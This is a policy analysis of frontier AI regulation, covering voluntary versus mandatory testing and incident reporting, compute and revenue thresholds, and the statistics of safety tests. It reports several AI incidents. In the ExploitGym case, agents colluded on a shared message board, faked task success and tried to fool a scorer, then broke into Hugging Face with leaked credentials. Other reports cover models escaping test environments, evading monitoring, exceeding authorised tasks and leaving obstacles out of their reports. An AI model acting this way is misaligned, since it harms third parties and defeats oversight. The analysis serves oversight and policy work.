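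Some British politicians and officials disagree with him. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that British lawmakers could still impose conditions on AI products sold in Britain. In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the proposed discretion as very broad and says it would reach companies anywhere in the world. The clause would not require every developer to test its systems, but proposing it suggests that the government does not rely entirely on companies' goodwill.

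Another argument against compulsion is that companies may share more when they aren't forced to. A company that faces penalties has reason to let its lawyers write the report and to disclose only what the law requires. If it has invited investigators in, it can show them whatever they turn out to need. Overly strict security requirements could also limit innovation and create barriers for small firms, according to RAND, an American research organisation.

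RAND also doubts that self-regulation is adequate, given competitive pressure and the companies' inconsistent approaches. ARI, which campaigns for a federal law, claims that all three leading developers have abandoned or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years. By September 2026, top AI executives were themselves asking for stronger federal and international regulation, according to Madison Mills's report for the news site Axios, *Scoop* (2026).

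### A shelved model and a pause in training

The best evidence that voluntary testing and disclosure are enough is OpenAI's decision to call off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters's source, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

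California's law sets no level of deception at which a company must hold back a model, except any the company has promised in its own framework. A developer that would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model also has a financial reason to ignore a bad test result. OpenAI nevertheless gave up a planned launch, which is much better evidence of good faith than a published policy. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

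But one shelved model is little evidence of how OpenAI treats bad results in general. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many models had produced worrying results and what OpenAI did about each. OpenAI also wrote the standard that the model failed, and it can lower that standard.

In the days before the Reuters story, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had breached the Australian portal, leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and tried to hack other websites, including some belonging to the US government. Mills reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models until it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". The pause must have been expensive, and it is further evidence that a company can restrain itself without an order. But OpenAI made both decisions under intense scrutiny, so they are a poor guide to what it would do under less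 scrutiny.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the worst incident of the year. Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure how well the models could hack.

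*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

- On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but any agent could create folders there, and others could read them. By the test designers' own estimate, 30–40% of the tasks were impossible.
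- Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag without breaking into the software. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it.
- On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on the platform would show them how the scorer worked.
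- On 11 July they found that uploading a malicious dataset would make Hugging Face's server hand over unrelated data. By the afternoon they were running their own code on its servers.
- On 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its own side, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and written reasoning, which explained why they attacked.

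The attack followed earlier warning signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents using the same package store to communicate in May, and causing an outage in early July by compromising it. OpenAI told the METR team that a model had first gained administrator access to the store on 26 June. In August, at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI described the agents' use of message boards since May. An outside expert who had heard about this activity in June might have told OpenAI to isolate the agents properly, but nobody can know whether OpenAI would have done so or whether that would have stopped the attack.

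The public knew about the break-in by 23 July, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it at a round table. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to a Fortune (2026) article on AI executives' demands for more detail. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also had to ask for details. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100m worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

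On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of an investigation. OpenAI was generous in several ways. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

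The extra access improved the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of some project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work. If a law had required OpenAI to hand over a fixed set of records instead, they might not have corrected the mistake. This is the best support in the case for the idea that voluntary access can reveal more than compulsory disclosure.

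But OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had just argued that a full investigation should look for the causes in training and assess the developer's countermeasures. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. The public therefore got a good account of one attack but much less independent evidence about whether another was likely.

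OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. The narrow scope therefore seems a more serious limitation than the redactions.

Voluntary access also affected the investigators. They write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their account weakens the argument from candour, because voluntary access can make investigators more cautious even if it makes the company more open.

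Even with a legal right of access, an official inspector would have had difficulty reviewing the transcripts in the six days the investigators had. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out, and it made mistakes that they noticed only later.

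### The Australian portal and the visa applications

The table gives the main dates for the incidents. Where the developer's date of discovery is not public, it shows the latest date by which the developer must have known.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 10–13 July | By 20 July | By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access | By 23 July; both companies published accounts | None in California, according to state officials; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
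| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | By September | September, from OpenAI | Late September, from Prime Minister Albanese | Australia had no AI law requiring it |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic test model | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October, from Anthropic | 9 October, from Anthropic and the State Department | No federal AI statute required it |
| "Tens of thousands" of episodes | Months up to September | Under review in September | Varies; most caused no known harm | 26 September, from unnamed sources; many details still private | Depends on the episode |

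The Hugging Face disclosure was quicker than the next two. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the system that breached the Australian health portal as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training. In June, it got into a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September, at least two months later, by emailing a general inbox that staff check once a day.

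The delay and the choice of inbox both reflect the lack of a reporting law, which left OpenAI to decide when to raise the alarm, whom to tell and how urgent to make it sound. Even a company with good intentions may not know which official to contact. A government could fix that part of the problem cheaply by naming a contact who is always on duty, whether or not the law requires companies to report.

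Anthropic's incident did less damage. One of its test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. An official said the department had processed none of the applications and the model had not compromised any department systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report on several incidents the next day, but the report did not name the systems affected. In response, the White House called such disclosures mandatory but did not specify a penalty.

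Anthropic's notice came at least 130 days after the first application and between 38 and 68 days after the August ones. The company may have been slow to notice the applications, slow to report them, or both. If it discovered the May application during a review in October, it reported promptly but had monitored its model badly. If it knew in June, it waited about four months to report it. The Australian case has the same ambiguity. Neither The Straits Times nor Aydogan gives a date of discovery.

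A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure. It would not shorten the delay before discovery, and it might even encourage companies not to look for incidents. The incidents discussed here are good evidence that affected governments learned late, but weaker evidence that developers knowingly kept quiet.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

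On 26 September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to get around monitoring. The number came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

The episodes include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which a company was trying to provoke bad behaviour as well as real-world events. Most are not known to have harmed anyone.

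The number of recorded incidents also depends on how often companies run tests, so a more careful company could easily have a worse-looking total. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a developer that ran a million such tests would record about 15,000 attempts, and one that ran 10,000 would record about 150.

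A government would need to know how many episodes happened outside a test, how many succeeded, how many affected someone outside the company, and how many runs the company had done. Anthropic's figure is useful because it comes with a rate and a description of the experiment. Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. But as long as each company chooses its own categories, outsiders cannot easily compare companies or add up their figures.

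The volume does support one criticism of voluntary practice, that companies were running agents on a scale that produced more suspicious behaviour than they could promptly examine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Reporting all of this behaviour to a regulator would only move the backlog. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 reports would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

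### Whether a legal duty would have brought out more

Some reporting laws were already in force during these events, but they contributed little to what the public learned. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, says the recent incidents came to light only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another.

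Supporters of the voluntary position can fairly point out that OpenAI did more than these laws required, since no statute obliged it to let METR into its offices. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure, and the laws have high thresholds and modest requirements. We cannot tell from this comparison what OpenAI would have disclosed under a duty that clearly applied. The incidents of 2026 include no such case, so they cannot prove that a stronger mandate would have worked.

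People outside the companies also cannot tell from the disclosures how often voluntary reporting succeeds, because they cannot count the undisclosed incidents. A developer that reveals 8 of 10 serious incidents looks the same to them as one that reveals 8 of 80. That uncertainty seems a stronger argument for legal duties than any of the individual delays. A public promise to disclose does not remove this uncertainty, because the company still decides which incidents the promise covers. A law could at least require companies to keep records that an inspector can search for unreported incidents.

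An inspector would have to examine models well before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were almost all copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product. The Australian breach involved a prototype in training, and the visa applications came from a test model. A duty that began only when a company released a model would not have covered most of this activity.

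## Deciding who is covered and when the duties begin

A frontier AI law has to define the few companies it covers without naming them, and the definition has to remain suitable for several years. A definition that is too broad puts unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns, while one that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models. The law can base coverage on training compute, revenue or spending, measured capability, or number of users, or it can let a regulator designate companies one by one. Most laws start with compute and add something else.

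| Law or bill | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Full duties only if revenue exceeded $500m in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the full duties; 10^23 for basic duties on documentation and copyright | The AI Office can designate a smaller model or exempt a larger one |
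| Michigan HB 4668 (not passed) | None | Over $5m of compute for the model, and over $100m for all the developer's models in 12 months |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | Training must also have cost over $100m |

The figures for New York, Michigan and SB 1047 come from CSIS. SB 53 places some duties on developers below the $500m revenue line, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that these smaller developers must report incidents and publish a short report on each frontier model they release. Developers above the line must also produce the safety framework and summaries of risk assessments. Illinois has now enacted SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It follows California's general approach but also puts duties on third-party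 evaluators.

### How to count compute

Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a formula. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these operations help predict the next token, and the other four help calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

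Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is 4% below California's line and almost ten times above the EU's.

An inspector could check the figure against the hardware. If the developer used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them 40% busy, the run would take about 56 days. If the chips were 42% busy over the same period, the total would be just over 10^26 operations. A developer this close to the threshold can choose the estimate that suits it, so the law should specify a method for calculating the total and require the developer to keep the underlying records.

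The model in our example will also go through fine-tuning, which trains it further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at tasks. Under SB 53, the operations used for both count toward the threshold, as do those used for any other material modification by the developer. The developer can use another 4 × 10^24 operations on the model before it crosses the threshold.

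Suppose its reinforcement learning involves 1.5 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. If both count, the model's total is 1.008 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but if only the learning counts, the total is 9.96 × 10^25 and the model falls short. SB 53's wording arguably includes both, but a drafter could easily make that explicit.

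A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. A recital of the EU AI Act counts the computing power used to generate such data toward the smaller model's training total. An earlier version of New York's bill had a separate rule for distilled models, which learn to imitate larger ones, if they cost at least $5m. CSIS suggests legislators may have dropped the rule because another technique might produce small, powerful models without distillation, and the rule would not cover them.

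### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December. Some of the models below this threshold advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so these models would stay below the threshold even under California's broad way of counting. One commenter on the post guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more.

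Fixed compute thresholds become outdated largely because algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months, and take less than 5 × 10^23 after three years. The rate may change, but a threshold that dates from an October 2023 order has already been through three years of such improvements.

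The largest training runs keep growing. Our World in Data, using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times California's threshold.

Drafters therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger must fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the leading models must rise as training runs grow, so a fixed number won't serve either aim for long. CSIS recognises that thresholds may need to move in either direction and notes that most of the frameworks it compared allow for updates. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January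 2027, and Anthropic's disclosure is an obvious first thing for it to consider.

Outsiders can't rely on public estimates to tell which models a law covers. In May 2026, Epoch listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. About half of the notable models in its database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. A company should have to declare how much compute it used, even if it believes the amount is below the law's threshold.

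Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost are poor proxies for risk but defend using them to trigger process regulation. If a law required developers above a threshold to register their models, the main harm from a badly set threshold would be some unnecessary paperwork. They add that compute and cost may be the only practical proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

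This defence is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but Anthropic's figures suggest that SB 53 has the opposite problem and leaves out models that probably belong in it. If registration costs so little, however, legislators can set the threshold for it much lower. A compute threshold of 10^25, or lower still, seems reasonable for registration and basic records, with more expensive duties reserved for developers that meet a further test.

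### Revenue, spending, capability, users and designation

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small companies that could not afford the full duties. California raised its threshold from $100m to $500m during the drafting of SB 53. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the stricter tier by moving its sales to a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A well-funded company that sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and stay in the lighter tier. The stricter duties also arrive late, because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $40m in 2026 and $3bn in 2027 would not reach the stricter tier until January 2028.

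Spending on compute is a more relevant measure. Michigan's bill would have counted a developer's total compute spending over 12 months as well as the cost of a single model. CSIS thinks this was aimed at cases like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6m to train but followed hundreds of experiments. An annual total would also cover a developer that makes several efficient models, each below the compute threshold.

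Spending tests are unstable because chip prices change. The 56-day run above takes about 67 million chip-hours, which cost $133m at $2 an hour but only $93m at $1.40. Under SB 1047, a fall in rental prices could have freed a developer from its duties even if its model exceeded the compute threshold. A company that owns its chips could also set a low internal price for using them. A law should therefore set a standard price per chip-hour or count chip-hours instead of dollars.

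A threshold based on capability comes closest to the actual concern, but someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the duty to test applies. A developer can avoid coverage by making little effort to draw out what its model can do. Benchmarks also become useless as thresholds once most models score near the maximum.

One possible early measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in November and suggested that laboratories use them to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can help forecast a model's strength but points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. A law that used loss alone would therefore miss abilities gained in that stage.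 Loss could still serve as an early warning, followed by tests of the finished model.

The number of users measures how many people a fault could reach. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission can take this into account when it designates a model. But a company can hide how many users it has by selling through resellers, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download. An unreleased model has no outside users, however dangerous it is. The number of users is useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a fault, but it should not decide whether a frontier developer has duties.

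Designation lets a regulator add an unusual model that the numerical tests miss. The EU's AI Office can do this for models below 10^25, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small specialised models may be dangerous too. SB 53's drafters removed a power for the attorney general to adjust who counted as a covered developer. They replaced it with the annual recommendations, which the legislature can act on only by passing a new law. This is more democratic, as CSIS says of an earlier version, but probably too slow for a model that becomes dangerous within months. A regulator can only designate a model it knows about, so designation works best alongside a low threshold for registration.

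How a law combines these tests matters as much as where it sets the thresholds. In California, the full duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer that stays below either one avoids them. If the law instead covered any developer that exceeded a compute threshold *or* spent heavily on compute over a year, a developer with high spending could not avoid the duties by training a very efficient model. A small company with one large model might then need an exemption, but the regulator could grant it publicly and later revoke it.

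### Duties on a model or on its developer

A law can apply a duty only to models above its threshold, or to all of a covered developer's comparable models. SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, one model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties concern only its frontier models. The law encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving its other general-purpose models.

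A large developer might have one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and five trained with 8 × 10^25. Duties attached to models would apply only to the first, even if customers mostly use the other five and one of those is the most capable, whereas duties attached to the developer would apply to all six. If the developer never trains the larger model, none of its models meets California's threshold, so neither approach covers any of them.

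Developer-level duties suit these companies because their security systems and incident procedures normally protect several models at once, and an attacker who gets into the network could target any of them, regardless of how much compute each used. The drawback is that a large company may also make a speech recogniser or a spam filter, which does not need a report on catastrophic risk. A sensible compromise is to apply security and incident-reporting duties to the developer, and to require tests for any general-purpose model that exceeds a lower compute threshold or roughly matches the developer's best model on agreed measures.

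### When each duty should start

The law can start different duties at different times, because a developer can protect a model's weights from the first day of training but cannot test the model until it exists.

| Moment | Duties that could start then | How a developer might avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Registration, security, incident reporting | Understate the planned compute or train in stages |
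| First internal use | Initial tests, limits on the model's access, monitoring | Call the use an experiment |
| Release | Full test results, a public report | Keep the model inside the company |
| Major modification | Repeat tests and an updated report | Split one large change into many small ones |

SB 53 covers a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to cross the law's threshold. The EU AI Act requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold. Both rules depend on the developer's plans and expectations, which can change. A drafter could add a trigger that doesn't depend on intentions, such as requiring notice when a training run reaches half the threshold.

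Release is the easiest moment to identify. SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party, which should include a limited launch to selected partners. It is also when the number of people exposed to the model rises most. But by then a model may have spent months running on company systems. If training starts on 1 January, staff begin using an early version on 1 May and the company releases the model on 1 October, duties that begin at release leave nine months uncovered, including five months of internal use. They also would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

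Duties that begin when a model is released will matter less and less if companies keep their best models for internal use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An earlier unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The newsletter suggests several possible reasons Anthropic did not release Model 2, including that it may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

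California requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An amendment made these summaries confidential and removed a requirement to publish such assessments. That seems a fair trade if officials read the summaries, because confidentiality may make a company more open about a model that its competitors don't know about.

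However, the schedule is too slow on its own. If staff started using a new model on 1 August, the state might not learn of it until the end of October, after the developer had built a successor. SB 53 also calls for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define that word. A better trigger would be the first time a model can act on company systems or reach the internet, whether the company calls this use, research or evaluation. The developer would send a short notice then and a fuller summary later.

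Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that such a summary could include. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute.

The EU's position on internal use is less clear. Kodama and Chen note that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission's guidelines provide for evaluations throughout a model's life. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe should probably expect questions about its earlier stages, but one that keeps a model permanently in the laboratory has a stronger argument that the Act does not apply. In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations that go further than either law. *Governor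 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

The law should count all changes to a model since its last full assessment, rather than judge each update separately. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets the developer describe in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. If a company ignores any update that adds less than 5% to a model's compute, ten updates of 3% each would add 34% without triggering a new test. Some important changes, such as giving a model new tools or removing a filter, need almost no compute, so the law should also cover changes in what the model can access.

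### Open weights, foreign developers and newcomers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or monitor most of their users. Its duties must therefore take effect before release, and its tests should include versions that others could make by removing safeguards or training the model further. SB 53 covers open release because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification.

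Responsibility is less clear when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one developer publishes a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 5 × 10^24. The resulting model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But the statute defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used that much, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

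The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This protects small companies that make minor changes, but it can miss a modification that uses little compute and removes the safeguards. Giving a regulator the power to designate a modified model would fill part of this gap.

A government's practical leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. It cannot easily inspect a training run in another country, but it can require a developer to show records of its security, tests and incidents from that run before selling the model domestically. The EU applies its duties to models deployed there, wherever their developers are based. Market access gives a government little leverage over a foreign company that only uses its model internally, or that publishes the weights and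 has no local business. If the weights are published, the law could put some duties on domestic companies that offer the model commercially, though they may know little about how the developer trained it.

A start-up that crosses the registration threshold could be required to declare its compute, protect its weights and report serious incidents at once, but get more time to meet the duties that need specialist staff or outside evaluators. The extra time should end early if its model proves as capable as those of the large developers. Under Newsom's recommendations, California would set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the state adopts this, it will need to keep the standards very light or define which companies count as AI companies, since a firm that adds a chatbot to its website has little in common with one that trains frontier models.

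A workable clause on coverage and timing must state:

- the compute line, the method of calculation, and whether generated data and reinforcement learning count;
- the alternative tests, such as annual spending on compute, and whether a developer must meet one or all of them;
- which duties apply to individual models and which to the whole developer;
- when each duty starts, including what counts as internal use;
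- how much cumulative change requires a new assessment;
- who is responsible for modified, open-weight and foreign models;
- who can change the thresholds or designate a model, how quickly, and how a developer can appeal.

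## Specifying tests whose results mean something

If a law only requires a developer to evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities, the developer can choose an easy test, run it briefly and truthfully report that it found none. A legislature can require the developer to also state what it was trying to find out, how hard it tried, and which result would have counted against the model. It can't fix the problem by writing the tests itself, because good tests can go out of date within months.

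### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a propensity test measures what it tends to do without being asked. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and account monitoring stop misuse.

OpenAI published results from tests of capability, propensity and safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures hacking ability. It also describes a propensity test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and has permission to attack only one target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI tested safeguards with a set of requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused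 91.5% of these requests, and Sol refused 59%.

The newer model was therefore better at hacking, less likely to exceed its instructions in this test, and harder to misuse. A regulator would think the risk had risen if it saw only the ExploitBench score, and fallen if it saw only the other results.

Which test matters most depends on the threat. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so the developer should base its security on what the model can do without safeguards. For an agent that works unsupervised, its tendencies matter at least as much as its capabilities.

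### From a named risk to a result

The laws start from broad categories of risk. In Kodama and Chen's summary, SB 53 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, autonomous cyberattacks, AI systems that independently commit crimes such as extortion, and systems that evade human control. The EU Code's list is similar but includes harmful manipulation. Nobody can test for "cyberattacks" in general, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code therefore also calls for developers to write detailed risk scenarios. A useful scenario names the attacker, the target and the harm, such as an untrained criminal who uses a model to take over a hospital's network.

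The scenario helps testers decide what to build. Many early hacking tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model looks for a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from these to custom-built networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders.

The developer then needs a claim that a test could contradict, such as "With its safeguards off, and given a week and $1,000 of computing, the model cannot take over a hardened company network without human help." This claim specifies the time, budget, target and amount of help, which makes it easier to disprove than "The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk."

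Before running the test, the developer should write down the result that would refute the claim. Suppose one success would refute it, and the model succeeds in 20% of runs. Five runs would produce no successes about 33% of the time (0.8^5), and 20 runs about 1% of the time. A developer that can choose the number of runs during testing could stop after five failures and declare the model safe. It is fair to let the number vary if the developer commits to a stopping rule beforehand. UK AISI's optstop tool, for example, keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

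Vague thresholds cause similar trouble. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Once the results are in, people can argue about what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly before it launched GPT-6 Astra, concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. A law could make it the default that an inconclusive test of a dangerous ability counts against the model.

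A model's failure means little unless the testers gave it a fair chance. UK AISI allowed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges and found that the model was still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. Testers should report the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools and any hints, and explain why they ended the test when they did.

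Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse, or they may mistake a refusal for inability. They need to test the safeguards separately, on the version customers will get.

Even small changes in test conditions can alter a result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so a customer who uses the same model without those instructions may see more of them. The developer's records should therefore list the exact model version, its instructions and tools, and the state of each safeguard, in enough detail for another team to repeat the test.

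### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer tries to break a safeguard 300 times and never succeeds. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. For any large number of trials without a failure, the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials.

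If people use the model 10 million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day. The test can't rule out that many failures with confidence, though it doesn't show that they will happen.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

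If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to support the one-in-a-million bound. Running millions of trials is feasible for short questions, since 3 million at one cent each would cost $30,000. But a long hacking test might cost $168 a run, and 3 million runs would cost about $504m.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the developer wrote only 30 prompts and repeated each ten times, the 300 trials may be little more informative than 30 independent ones, which give an upper bound of 9.5%. If an automated grader misses a fifth of failures, the bound from 300 independent trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

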